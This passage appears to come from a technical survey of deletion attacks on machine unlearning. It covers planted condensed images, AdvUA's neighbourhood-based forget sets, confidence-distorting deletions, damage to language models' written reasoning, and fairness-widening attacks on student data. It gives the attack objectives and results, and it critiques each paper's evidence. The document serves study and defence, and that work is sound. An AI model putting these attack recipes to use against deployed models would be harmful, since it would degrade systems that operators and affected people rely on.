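With $L = 1$, $M = 0.1$, $N = 10{,}000$ and $k = 100$, the minimum moves by at most

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 100}{0.1 \times 10{,}000} = 0.2.$$

Whether 0.2 is large depends on the scale of the parameters. The two conditions can both hold only in a limited region, because a parabola eventually rises faster than any fixed rate $L$. Here, every allowed setting is within $2L/M = 20$ of the one that best suits any given training point. Deleting 1% of the points therefore moves the optimum by at most 0.2, which is 1% of that maximum distance.

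The bound limits the change in accuracy only indirectly. Suppose all inputs have length at most 1 and a linear classifier labels each input $x$ by the sign of its score, $\theta^\top x$. Then no score can change by more than 0.2, so only inputs that score between $-0.2$ and $0.2$ can get a different label. Accuracy can't change much if few inputs lie that close to the boundary, but the bound gives little protection if most of them do.

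Deep networks don't meet the bound's conditions. Their losses have many minima and flat directions, where the curvature is zero. The bound grows without limit as $M$ approaches zero. In the example above it is 20 at $M = 0.001$, and at $M = 0$ there is no bound. The proof also assumes that training finds the single lowest point, but two training runs of a network on identical data can end with very different parameters and equal accuracy. The bound can apply to a network's last layer if the operator keeps the other layers fixed and trains the last one with enough regularisation, which adds the missing curvature. Even then, the bound only covers exact retraining, and an approximate update could move the parameters much further.

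### A limit on how many votes can change

The vote-counting guarantee for sharded models covers deep networks. If 35 of 50 models vote for one label and 15 for another, nine deletions can at worst narrow the vote to 26 to 24, which leaves the prediction unchanged, but a tenth could produce a tie.

This requires each point to stay in the same shard. If the operator assigned points by their position in a list, one deletion could shift every later point and change many shards. A rule based only on the point itself, such as a hash of its contents, avoids this.

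Training also has to be repeatable, so that the same shard always produces the same model. Otherwise, retraining all 50 models could change the votes of models whose shards had lost no data. This matters less under SISA, because the operator doesn't retrain those models. The count also assumes that each model casts one vote, so a system that averages the models' probabilities needs a different calculation.

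The guarantee covers one input at a time. To lower overall accuracy, an attacker has to use the same nine deletions against every input, which is harder than attacking each input separately. But nine deletions are only 0.018% of a training set of 50,000 points. With 100 deletions, the attacker could remove two points from every shard, and the guarantee would no longer apply. Most votes would probably stay the same, because each shard would still have about 998 of its 1,000 points, but the counting argument can't prove that they would.

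### The unlearning usability attack

Ma and colleagues report an attack in which withdrawing no more than 1% of the training data lowered accuracy by up to 50%. The attacker contributes helpful data before training and later asks the operator to delete it. The requests match the operator's records, so a check that compares them with the stored data won't reject them.

The points are not ordinary photographs, however. They are the condensed images mentioned earlier, which the attacker makes from real data $T$ by solving

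$$\min_{C}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta} \left\| \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} \varphi_\theta(x) - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{m \in C} \varphi_\theta(m) \right\|^2.$$

Here $C$ is the set of condensed images and $\varphi_\theta(x)$ is the representation of image $x$ in a network with randomly drawn parameters $\theta$. The optimiser adjusts the pixels until the few condensed images have nearly the same average representation as the real ones. It does this separately for each class and over many random networks, so the result doesn't depend on the network the operator uses. This isn't a pure deletion attack, because the attacker made the condensed images and planted them in the training set.

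The operator in the experiments used one of four approximate methods: amnesiac unlearning, gradient ascent (which Ma and colleagues call the negative gradient method), and the first-order and second-order updates. The last two replaced the planted images' influence with that of slightly altered copies. Ma and colleagues first tuned each method to remove ordinary images with little loss of accuracy, then used the same settings for the planted ones. They didn't let the operator repair the model by training it further on other people's data.

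The table shows ResNet-18's test accuracy in per cent with 100 planted images, about 0.2% of each training set. The "Never planted" column comes from a separate control in which Ma and colleagues trained on the original data alone.

| Dataset | With planted images | Never planted | Amnesiac | Negative gradient | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.06 | 98.69 | 44.33 | 76.10 | 60.18 | 51.73 |
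| FashionMNIST | 93.56 | 93.59 | 43.47 | 49.53 | 64.88 | 62.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.52 | 89.72 | 10.25 | 69.79 | 67.36 | 57.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.38 | 64.11 | 3.17 | 41.76 | 35.62 | 42.86 |

Full retraining would produce a model never trained on the planted images, so its expected accuracy is the figure in the "Never planted" column. On that basis, the missing data lowered accuracy by 0.37 points on MNIST and 0.27 on CIFAR-100, and did not lower it on the other two datasets. The unlearning methods caused the rest of the drop, including about 79 points under amnesiac unlearning on CIFAR-10.

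The attack fails under retraining because the retained data can replace the planted images. Each planted image is a condensed summary of real images, which are usually still in the training set. The attack therefore supports the claim that a few points can carry a lot of information, but the retraining control shows that the model can do without them.

The choice of points still matters a great deal if the operator uses one of these four methods. Removing 100 ordinary CIFAR-10 images left accuracy at 86.01% under amnesiac unlearning and above 89% under the other three. The attacker doesn't need much knowledge of the training data. An attacker with access to only 2% of CIFAR-10 used condensed images to reduce accuracy to 10.23% under amnesiac unlearning and to between 74% and 78% under the others. In another test, the attacker had none of the training data and condensed images from a related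 dataset. This also did more damage than removing ordinary points, but on Tiny-ImageNet, when the planted images were 1% of the data, the extra loss was only 5 to 11 percentage points for three of the four methods.

### Data strikes

A large group might still do harm under retraining even if a small one can't do much. *Data Leverage* (2020) defines a data strike as people withholding or deleting their data to reduce what an organisation can train on. It suggests predicting the effect from learning curves, which plot a model's performance against the amount of training data. Suppose error is proportional to $N^{-0.3}$, where $N$ is the amount of training data, and is now 10%. Losing a random 1% of the data would raise the error to 10.03%, while losing a random 30% would raise it to about 11.1%.

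In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes against a film recommender by withholding all the strikers' ratings and training it on the rest. Their smaller dataset, MovieLens-1M, has a million ratings from 6,040 users, and their larger one has 20 times as many ratings. They scored the recommender by counting how many of the films each user liked in the test ratings were also at the top of its list.

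With all the data, the system placed 77.4% of liked films correctly. After a random 30% of users went on strike, this fell to 76.7%. That 0.7-point drop removed half the benefit of personalised recommendations, because ranking films by their average rating scores only 1.4 points below the full system. Vincent and colleagues argue that the small difference in accuracy greatly understates the value of this benefit, since Netflix has valued its own personalised recommendations at $1 billion.

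The strikers themselves bore much of the loss because they could no longer get personal recommendations. Among other users, a 30% strike removed 25.4% of the benefit on the smaller dataset but only 4.2% on the larger one. Removing 25.4% on the larger dataset would have required 77% of users to strike. Vincent and colleagues think the larger dataset repeats the same patterns of taste more often, which fits the evidence from pruning.

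Strikes by organised groups did more targeted damage. When half the women on the smaller dataset went on strike, the score fell by 0.38% for the remaining women and by 0.09% for men. When users under 18 went on strike, it fell by 0.27% for those who stayed and by 0.03% for everyone else. In 34 of 50 groups, the strike hurt the remaining users more than a random strike with the same number of ratings.

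The most effective group was the 10% of users who had rated the most films. A strike by half of them did 1.84 times the expected harm to other users, but the score fell by less than 1%. These strikers were about 300 people, or 5% of users, but they removed about a fifth of all the ratings. A small share of users can therefore delete a large share of the training points.

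## Weakening resistance to adversarial inputs and distorting confidence

A deletion attack can leave a model's predictions unchanged but make them easier to change with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. In a typical CIFAR-10 test, the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which people barely notice. FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) makes the whole change in one step, moving every value in the direction that raises the loss. PGD (projected gradient descent) takes several smaller steps and stays within the limit. CW (Carlini and Wagner) searches for a change that raises a wrong label's score above the right one's.

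The main defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on altered inputs. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *MUter*, write it as

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le r} \ell(x_i+\delta_i;\theta).$$

The inner maximization finds the worst alteration $\delta_i$ of each training input $x_i$ within the limit $r$, and the outer minimization fits the model to the altered inputs. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test inputs, and robust accuracy is accuracy on test inputs under attack.

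### Losing robustness while keeping accuracy

A deletion can make a linear classifier easier to attack without changing its accuracy on unaltered inputs. Suppose the classifier labels an image "cat" if the score $w^\top x$ is positive. Changing every entry of $x$ by at most $r$ can move the score by at most $r\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. A cat image is therefore safe from attack only if its score is above $r\|w\|_1$. If $r\|w\|_1$ stays at 2 while a deletion lowers the image's score from 3 to 1, the model still labels the unaltered image correctly, so an operator who checks only clean accuracy would see no change, but an attacker can now push the score down to $-1$.

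Experiments on data pruning show that missing data alone can weaken a model's resistance to adversarial inputs, since this can happen even after full retraining. In *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation*, Nieth, Altstidl and colleagues (2024) removed part of CIFAR-10 and repeated adversarial training on the rest. They ranked images by how much the model's confidence in the right label fluctuated during training, measured either on the clean images or on altered ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

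| Share removed | How they chose the images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.42 | 54.19 |
| 25% | Random | 79.22 | 47.58 |
| 25% | Fluctuation on altered images | 83.90 | 52.58 |
| 50% | Random | 77.38 | 44.93 |
| 50% | Fluctuation on altered images | 80.19 | 41.04 |
| 50% | Fluctuation on clean images | 75.44 | 33.86 |

When half the data was removed, ranking on altered images gave better clean accuracy but worse robust accuracy than random removal. Ranking on clean images lowered robust accuracy by 11 points relative to random removal, but clean accuracy by only 2. These rankings were meant to preserve robustness, so an attacker trying to destroy it could presumably do more damage. But the attacker would need 25,000 deletions to match this experiment, and when only 25% of the data was removed, the same kind of ranking did less harm than random removal.

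Maroto and Frossard (2024), in *PUMA*, found a smaller effect with much more data, training on CIFAR-10 plus a million generated images. Removing the easiest 22% raised clean accuracy from 87.87% to 88.87% but lowered robust accuracy from 58.57% to 57.40%. Their explanation is that adversarial training can push an image that is close to the true boundary between two classes across it while keeping the old label, so the model learns from a wrong example. Easy images lie far from the boundary and dilute these errors, so removing them makes the errors a larger share of the remaining data.

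In the same set-up, removing a random 22% lowered robust accuracy by 0.3 points, whereas removing a random 25% in Nieth and colleagues' test lowered it by 6.6 points. The networks and attacks differed, but the gap fits the earlier evidence that large datasets contain many substitutes for any one image.

### Random deletion from a defended model

Zhao and colleagues first tested robustness with random deletions. They used the first-order update to remove 2% to 10% of the training images from adversarially trained models for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Robust accuracy fell substantially. Models without adversarial training were less susceptible, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to adversarial training's heavy reliance on training data.

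The removal algorithm may have caused much of this loss. Liu and colleagues show that ordinary unlearning updates leave out part of a point's influence on an adversarially trained model. When the parameters move, the worst alteration of every training image moves too, and this changes the loss again. The correct curvature for one training point is

$$\partial_{\theta\theta}\ell \;-\; \partial_{\theta\delta}\ell\,(\partial_{\delta\delta}\ell)^{-1}\,\partial_{\delta\theta}\ell,$$

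where the subscripts mark second derivatives with respect to the parameters and the alteration. Ordinary second-order updates use only $\partial_{\theta\theta}\ell$. The subtracted part describes how the parameters and the alterations respond to each other.

In tests on logistic regression, six ordinary updates clearly lost robust accuracy as more data was removed, up to 5%. The corrected update kept robust accuracy high and stayed closest to a retrained model, which suggests that little of the loss came from the missing data. Speed still gives operators a strong reason to accept an approximate update. For one deletion from a CIFAR-10 network, the corrected update took 3.81 seconds and retraining took 5,224 seconds, even though only the last layer needed training.

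Robustness after unlearning also depends on how the operator trained the original model. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) compares networks before and after "grokking", an improvement on new data that comes long after a network has fitted its training data. After unlearning, the grokked networks resisted PGD attacks better at every attack strength.

### How AdvUA chooses its deletions

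In Zhao and colleagues' adversarial unlearning attack (AdvUA), the attacker picks a victim input $x$ that the model classifies correctly even when it is adversarially altered, then requests deletions so that an alteration of the same size will cause a misclassification. The deleted training points should be close to $x$ and lie in the direction an adversarial alteration would push it.

Closeness is measured in the network's last internal representation, written $\rho(x)$ here, after unlearning. Let $d_i$ be the distance from $\rho(x)$ to the representation of its $i$-th nearest training point, and $d_{\max}$ the largest of the $K$ distances. The sparsity of the neighbourhood is

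$$T(x) = -a\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{d_i}{d_{\max}+\beta}\right)^{-1} + \frac{1-a}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} d_i^2,$$

where $a$ is a weight between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is there to prevent division by zero.

The part with the logarithm is large when most neighbours are near the outer edge of the neighbourhood. Without $\beta$ and the weight, two neighbours at distances 1 and 2 give about 2.9, while distances 1.8 and 2 give about 19. Multiplying every distance by ten would leave these values unchanged, so the formula adds the average squared distance to account for how far away the neighbours are in absolute terms.

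The direction term is a cosine. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on $x$ with respect to its representation, which gives the adversarial direction. For neighbour $x_i$,

$$c_i = \frac{(\rho(x_i)-\rho(x))^\top g}{\|\rho(x_i)-\rho(x)\|\;\|g\|}.$$

This is 1 if the neighbour lies exactly in the adversarial direction and $-1$ if it lies on the opposite side. For one victim, the attacker looks for the forget set that maximises

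$$T(x) - \frac{b}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i,$$

with $b$ setting the weight of direction. The minus sign is there because the sum covers the neighbours that remain. To lower it, the attacker has to remove those in the adversarial direction, which opens a gap on the side where the altered input will go. Zhao and colleagues search for the set greedily or by relaxing the keep-or-delete choice, and only afterwards compute the alteration itself.

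In a test of this idea, inputs that had resisted attack before unlearning but failed afterwards tended to have sparser neighbourhoods than those that still resisted. This is a correlation, and the first-order update offers a simpler explanation. The update moves the parameters in a direction that increases the loss on the deleted points. If those points resemble $x$ and have similar gradients, the same move directly increases the loss on $x$, whether or not the gap in the data matters.

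### Success against chosen targets

The main experiments used adversarially trained networks and the first-order update. With 100 deletions per target, AdvUA succeeded about 88% of the time on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and PGD, and about 90% of the time on SVHN with CW. Random deletions did poorly. Deleting the nearest training images did slightly better but still fell well short of AdvUA.

That last comparison favours AdvUA because the other method measured distance between raw pixels. Barash and colleagues had already used a network's representation to find neighbours, and a baseline that did the same would show how much the direction term adds.

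The budget for each target is 100 deletions, or 0.2% of CIFAR-10's training set. The 88% success rate is measured only on inputs that resisted the attack before the deletions, so the starting rate is zero by construction. It does not mean that robust accuracy fell by 88 points.

To lower robust accuracy by 5 points on 10,000 test images, an attacker has to make 500 more of them fail. At a success rate of 88%, this means attacking about 568 targets. If each needs its own 100 deletions, the rough total is 56,800, more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Targets could share deletions, and one forget set might weaken similar inputs too, so the true number could be far lower. But the experiments don't measure robust accuracy over the whole test set after an attack. The main paper also doesn't give clean accuracy after the chosen deletions, which an operator would need to judge whether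 the attack is hard to notice.

The evidence closest to exact unlearning comes from SISA, where AdvUA reached a success rate of about 66% with CW after 50 deletions per target on CIFAR-10. A faulty parameter update can't explain this result, but the test has no random baseline. Random deletions under SISA changed 47% of the targeted predictions in the earlier experiments on health surveys, so it's impossible to tell how much of the 66% comes from the choice of points.

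Liu and colleagues object that SISA doesn't suit adversarial training at all, because its shards must be independent, while the model's parameters and the alterations to its training inputs depend on each other. This seems too strong, because each shard's model can compute alterations against itself using only its own data, which keeps the shards independent. The difficulty is that an attacker targets the models' combined vote, which none of them was trained against.

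*The Unseen Threat* (2026) examines how approximate unlearning methods with formal guarantees can still produce models that differ from retrained ones on slightly perturbed inputs. An operator would therefore have to test robustness separately instead of inferring it from the guarantee.

### Transfer and model stealing

An attacker without access to the target model can use a substitute model to choose the deletions and create the altered images. Zhao and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with ResNet-50 as the substitute and FGSM to alter the images.

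| Deletions | Success on VGG-19 (%) | Success on DenseNet-121 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 61 |
| 10 | 88 | 88 |
| 20 | 88 | 90 |
| 30 | 92 | 96 |

The gain on DenseNet-121 is 35 points, but these models had no adversarial training, and the attack already worked on most inputs without any deletions. The baseline also deletes nothing, so the table doesn't show whether chosen deletions help more than random ones. The altered images also differ, because with deletions the attacker computes them on the substitute after unlearning, and that alone might make them transfer better.

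The same deletions can help someone copy a model. In model stealing, an attacker submits inputs, records the model's answers and trains a copy on them. Inputs near the decision boundary reveal the most, but they are hard to find. Zhao and colleagues used AdvUA to weaken the model around the attacker's queries so that the answers would reveal more about the boundary. On Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, a copy built from 100 queries reached 85.71% test accuracy with the deletions and 45.24% without them. With 400 queries, the figures were 92.22% and 86.11%, so the main benefit of the deletions in this test, on a very small problem, was to reduce the number of queries needed.

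### What the robustness theorems cover

Zhao and colleagues support AdvUA with two theorems. One, about local density, is that the expected number of training points within a given distance of an input is proportional to the size of the training set, which is true of any independent random sample. However, the specific lower bound they give is wrong. For 100-dimensional Gaussian data with variance 1 in each direction, the bound implies that at least 56% of the points lie within squared distance 15 of the centre, but the average squared distance is 100 and almost no points are that close.

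The proportional decline also describes random deletion. Deleting 100 of 50,000 images at random removes 0.2% of each neighbourhood on average. AdvUA works by concentrating its deletions in one place, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

The other theorem compares robust error after training on $n_1$ points with robust error after training on a smaller set of $n_2$. The data come from two Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions with noise level $\sigma$, and the classifier is a simple average of the labelled inputs. The smaller set gives at least as high an error, with high probability, if

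$$n_1 \ge c_2 r^2\sqrt{d}, \qquad n_2 \le \frac{r^2\sigma^2}{8\log d}, \qquad \sigma \le c_1 d^{1/4}.$$

Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants whose values the theorem leaves open, and $r$ is at most ½. Dividing the first condition by the second and inserting the third gives

$$\frac{n_1}{n_2} \;\ge\; \frac{8c_2\sqrt{d}\,\log d}{\sigma^2} \;\ge\; \frac{8c_2}{c_1^2}\,\log d.$$

The gap between the two training sets must therefore grow with $\log d$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if both constants are 1, the larger set must be at least 64 times the size of the smaller one. Deleting 100 images from a set of 50,000 leaves the original set only 1.002 times the size of the remaining one.

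The conditions are even stricter than this ratio implies, because they limit the smaller set to $c_1^2\sqrt{d}/(32\log d)$ points. For CIFAR-10 that is about $0.22\,c_1^2$, which is less than one image unless $c_1$ is above 2.1. The theorem therefore applies to robust learning from very little data, but it can't explain why a few deletions would weaken a model trained on tens of thousands of images.

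### Making correct predictions look uncertain

Operators often rely on a model's confidence as well as its labels. A clinic might accept confident diagnoses and send uncertain ones to a doctor. *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes deletion requests meant to change the model's confidence on chosen inputs without changing its predicted labels.

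To make the model underconfident, the attacker minimises the gap between the predicted label and its nearest rival. Write $p_c(x_v)$ for the probability that the unlearned model gives label $c$ on target $x_v$, and $\hat{y}_v$ for the predicted label. The loss is

$$\ell_1 = \sum_v \max\Big(p_{\hat{y}_v}(x_v) - \max_{c \ne \hat{y}_v} p_c(x_v),\; 0\Big).$$

If the model gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 6%, the gap is 0.84. The loss reaches zero when the two labels tie, so the attacker has no reason to reduce the gap further. But if $\hat{y}_v$ is the original label, the loss is also zero once "dog" has overtaken "cat", so the loss doesn't by itself guarantee that the model still predicts "cat".

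A second term keeps the target's predicted probabilities from standing out. Qian and colleagues observed that models tend to be underconfident on inputs with many close neighbours and overconfident on isolated ones. They average the predicted probabilities of held-out inputs that share the target's predicted label and lie in dense regions, then penalise the target for departing from that average, as measured by the KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). This probably also helps to keep the target's label, since the model assigns that label to every input in the average.

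Optimising over the forget set directly would take too much computation, so the attacker uses an approximation. If unlearning subtracts a small step $\tau\Psi$ from the model's parameters, the attacker's combined loss changes by about $-\tau\,\nabla\ell_3^\top\Psi$, where $\ell_3$ is $\ell_1$ plus the weighted second term. To lower this loss, the attacker looks for deletions whose $\Psi$ points in the same direction as $\nabla\ell_3$, restarting the search several times from random points. The candidates for deletion are the target's nearest neighbours in the training data.

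Qian and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-100 (100 classes of ImageNet) and ISIC 2018, a set of skin-lesion images. They measured the damage mainly by expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. If a model is 70% confident on a group of inputs and right on 90% of them, that group's gap is 0.2.

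The table shows this error for ResNet-18 with the first-order update before deletion, after random deletion and after chosen deletion. It covers a combined attack meant to cause both overconfidence and underconfidence, so it doesn't show how well the underconfidence attack works alone.

| Source of the confidence figure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own probabilities | 0.100 / 0.100 / 0.338 | 0.204 / 0.209 / 0.431 | 0.139 / 0.191 / 0.353 |
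| Average of several networks | 0.115 / 0.115 / 0.287 | 0.204 / 0.207 / 0.391 | 0.153 / 0.151 / 0.255 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.138 / 0.138 / 0.242 | 0.215 / 0.206 / 0.293 | 0.157 / 0.199 / 0.347 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.096 / 0.097 / 0.206 | 0.209 / 0.206 / 0.282 | 0.157 / 0.143 / 0.190 |

Operators fit temperature scaling and isotonic regression on held-out data to make a model's confidence match its accuracy. Chosen deletions raised calibration error in every case, though isotonic regression limited the damage. Random deletions mostly had little effect, so the choice of points matters for this unlearning update. Adversarial training, which the paper also tried as a defence, did not stop the attack.

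These numbers are hard to compare with the rest of the evidence. The main paper gives no request budget. When it compares the attack with earlier ones that aim at wrong labels, it measures the error only on inputs whose labels stayed the same, and doesn't report how many did. The starting errors also look noisy, because on CIFAR-10 the network with temperature scaling, which should reduce the error, starts with a larger one than the uncorrected network.

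Qian and colleagues report that forget sets chosen for the first-order update also disrupted confidence under SISA, an exact unlearning method, but they didn't test full retraining. Their theorem does little to show that such attacks would work against exact unlearning. For a simple two-label model with $d$ features and $n$ training points, it shows that overconfidence grows roughly in proportion to $d/n$. Deleting 100 of 50,000 points would therefore raise overconfidence by about 0.2%, while an underconfidence attack is meant to lower confidence.

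### Keeping the answer and damaging the reasoning

In a follow-up from the same group, *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They call an attack "exact" when it deletes unaltered training texts, but all the unlearning methods they use are approximate.

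One attack by Chen and colleagues degrades a model's reasoning but preserves its final answers. They scored both by how much of the reference text the model reproduced. In one test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the reasoning score fell by about 40% when they removed 2% of the data and about 70% when they removed 10%. The score for the final answers stayed at least as high as before, so an operator who checked only answers would miss the damage. They don't say whether the deleted texts were unaltered in this test, so it may not be a pure deletion attack.

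Another experiment did use unaltered texts. On Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, chosen deletions almost completely destroyed its ability to produce the right text on the targeted examples, while random deletions lowered the score by about 38%. The unlearning method, RMU, disrupts the model's internal representations, so even random requests did a lot of harm. The experiment had no retrained model for comparison, so it can't show whether the chosen texts were hard to replace or whether deleting them merely directed RMU's disruption towards the targets.

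## Widening the gap between groups

A deletion attack can make a model less fair to one group of people while barely changing its overall accuracy. If a group makes up 1% of the people a model makes predictions about, a rise of ten percentage points in that group's error rate lowers overall accuracy by only 0.1 points. An attacker could try to cause this by adding poisoned data or by deleting data, such as the student records from which a model learns that members of a small group often do well.

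### How to measure a gap

Take a model that predicts which students will pass a course. Let $s$ be a student's group ($a$ or $b$), $y$ the real result and $\hat{y}$ the prediction, with 1 for a pass. Demographic parity requires the model to predict a pass equally often in both groups, whatever the real results. The demographic parity gap is

$$\big|P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=a) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=b)\big|.$$

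Equalized odds requires the model to treat the groups alike among students with the same real result. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of passing students whom the model predicts to pass, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failing students whom it wrongly predicts to pass. The equalized odds gap is

$$\tfrac12\Big(\big|\text{TPR}_a - \text{TPR}_b\big| + \big|\text{FPR}_a - \text{FPR}_b\big|\Big).$$

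Suppose the true-positive rates are 0.80 in group $a$ and 0.76 in group $b$, and the false-positive rates are 0.10 and 0.08. The gap is $(0.04 + 0.02)/2 = 0.03$. If deletions lower group $b$'s rates to 0.68 and 0.07, the gap becomes $(0.12 + 0.03)/2 = 0.075$. The relative increase is $(0.075 - 0.03)/0.03 = 1.5$, so the gap is two and a half times as large as before. The model now misses eight more of every 100 passing students in group $b$.

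The two measures can give different results. If 60% of group $a$ and 40% of group $b$ really pass, a model that is always right has an equalized odds gap of zero but a demographic parity gap of 0.2. Neither measure shows which group is worse off, because both ignore the sign of the difference.

Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly. It compares people instead of group averages, so it needs a rule for who counts as similar.

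### Random deletion from one group

Zhao and colleagues removed the records of randomly chosen white defendants from COMPAS, a dataset used to predict which criminal defendants will reoffend. White defendants were the smaller of the two racial groups they compared, and after the removals both the demographic parity gap and the equalized odds gap widened.

This required no skill in choosing records, but it did require many deletions. The test removed up to half of the white defendants, which is about 1,200 records if they make up a third of the roughly 7,200 in COMPAS. On the paper's graph, both gaps stay between 0.2 and 0.4, so they were already large before any deletions. The main paper doesn't name the unlearning method used for the graph, so part of the increase may come from the method itself.

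Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair*, found much less harm. They trained a small neural network on COMPAS and two larger datasets, Adult (which predicts income) and Bank (which predicts whether a customer will take out a term deposit). Deleting a random 1% to 20% of all records had no clear effect on fairness. Deleting half the records of either the advantaged or the disadvantaged group and retraining from scratch changed fairness only slightly.

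They also tested a version of SISA in which the operator puts data from the people most likely to request deletion into the same few shards to reduce retraining. After one-sided deletions, this version had the best disparate impact in nine of ten comparisons. Disparate impact is the ratio between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions, and 1 is ideal.

A bad model can still score well on this measure. If a model gives everyone the same answer, its ratio is a perfect 1 and both of its gaps are zero. This is a real risk on the Bank data, where 98% of the records have the same label.

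SISA could also harm small groups. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding reduces accuracy more on complex tasks when each shard has fewer examples of each class. If a group's 30 examples are split across 20 shards, each model trains on only one or two of them. Zhang and colleagues saw no consistent effect on fairness from using 5 to 20 shards, but most groups in their data were far larger.

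### An attack on student data

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Fairness in Educational Data Mining*, choose the deletions to widen the gap. Their attacker looks for the forget set $S$ that maximises

$$L_{\text{fair}}\big(D \setminus S;\, \theta_u(S)\big) - \lambda\, L_{\text{train}}\big(D \setminus S;\, \theta_u(S)\big).$$

The fairness loss $L_{\text{fair}}$ grows as the model treats the groups more differently. Subtracting the training loss $L_{\text{train}}$ penalises forget sets that make the model less accurate, so the operator is less likely to notice the attack. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 in the experiments. The attacker relaxes the keep-or-delete choice as described earlier, takes 30 optimisation steps from each of four random starting points and keeps the best result.

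The paper has two versions of the fairness loss. Both compare every student $i$ in one group with every student $j$ in the other who has the same real result. Write $F(x)$ for the model's raw scores on student $x$, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the sizes of the groups. The individual loss averages the squared differences:

$$L_{\text{ind}} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_2}\sum_{i,j:\,y_i=y_j} \big\|F(x_i) - F(x_j)\big\|^2.$$

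The group loss should allow differences in opposite directions to cancel, so that only a difference between the group averages remains. But the printed formula takes the length of each difference before adding them up:

$$L_{\text{group}} = \Bigg(\frac{1}{n_1 n_2}\sum_{i,j:\,y_i=y_j} \big\|F(x_i) - F(x_j)\big\|\Bigg)^{2}.$$

Lengths are never negative, so they can't cancel each other out. Suppose each group has two students with the same real result, and the model gives each student a single score, 3 for one and 1 for the other in both groups. The printed loss is 1, and it rises to 9 if the scores spread to 5 and −1, even though the two groups are identical in both cases. An attacker using this formula could waste deletions on spreading out the scores within each group.

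This may be a misprint. It doesn't undermine the measured results, because Qian and colleagues judged the attack by the equalized odds gap itself. It could help explain why the individual loss also widened that gap in their tests, though less than the group loss did.

They used three datasets:

- OULAD, from the Open University, has 21,562 students after cleaning and records whether each passed a course.
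- Student Performance has 649 students with high or low final grades.
- xAPI-Edu-Data has 480 students with low, middle or high grades. The equalized odds gap needs two outcomes, and the paper doesn't explain how it reduced these three to two.

Qian and colleagues tested the attack on logistic regression and on neural networks with one or two hidden layers of 100 neurons. They compared it with random deletions from the whole training set, from the smaller group alone and from the larger group alone. The main tests used gender as the sensitive attribute and the first-order update as the unlearning method.

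The attack widened the gap far more than any kind of random deletion. With logistic regression on Student Performance, the relative increase was about 2.1, compared with less than 0.1 for the random baselines. But the paper doesn't state how many students the attacker had removed, so the result doesn't show how much a few requests can widen the gap.

### How large the gaps became

Logistic regression on Student Performance started with a gap of 0.036. A relative increase of 2.1 would raise it to about 0.11, which is serious for the students concerned but not extreme. Logistic regression on OULAD already had a gap of 0.108 before any deletions.

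Even 0.11 is uncertain, because small starting gaps inflate relative increases. Suppose the gap rises from 0.01 to 0.07 in one run and from 0.06 to 0.12 in another. The gap rises by 0.06 both times, but the relative increases are 6 and 1, which average 3.5. The average gap rises from 0.035 to 0.095, a relative increase of only 1.7.

This could easily have happened here. Qian and colleagues report a standard error of 0.0101 for the starting gap over ten runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.032 between runs. That is almost as large as the average gap, so some runs probably started with a gap close to zero. If the paper averaged the ratios from separate runs, the final gap could be well below 0.11.

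With so few students, a handful of changed predictions can also change the gap a lot. Suppose a fifth of the 649 students are in the test set and 20 of the low-grade students there are women. If the model changes its prediction for one of these women, the women's false-positive rate changes by 0.05 and the equalized odds gap by 0.025. Three such changes would account for the rise from 0.036 to 0.11. Averaging over ten runs reduces this noise, but if the runs reuse the same few hundred students, the result may not hold for other students.

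The table shows the starting gap for gender and the test accuracy, in per cent, before and after the attacker had whole records deleted.

| Dataset | Model | Starting gap | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OULAD | Logistic regression | 0.108 | 74.92 | 77.97 | +3.05 |
| OULAD | One hidden layer | 0.056 | 84.64 | 78.74 | −5.90 |
| OULAD | Two hidden layers | 0.045 | 84.74 | 80.29 | −4.45 |
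| Student Performance | Logistic regression | 0.036 | 91.49 | 90.05 | −1.44 |
| Student Performance | One hidden layer | 0.043 | 92.51 | 91.08 | −1.43 |
| Student Performance | Two hidden layers | 0.035 | 91.03 | 91.28 | +0.25 |
| xAPI-Edu-Data | Logistic regression | 0.052 | 82.64 | 75.97 | −6.67 |
| xAPI-Edu-Data | One hidden layer | 0.047 | 84.58 | 80.83 | −3.75 |
| xAPI-Edu-Data | Two hidden layers | 0.041 | 82.29 | 81.08 | −1.21 |

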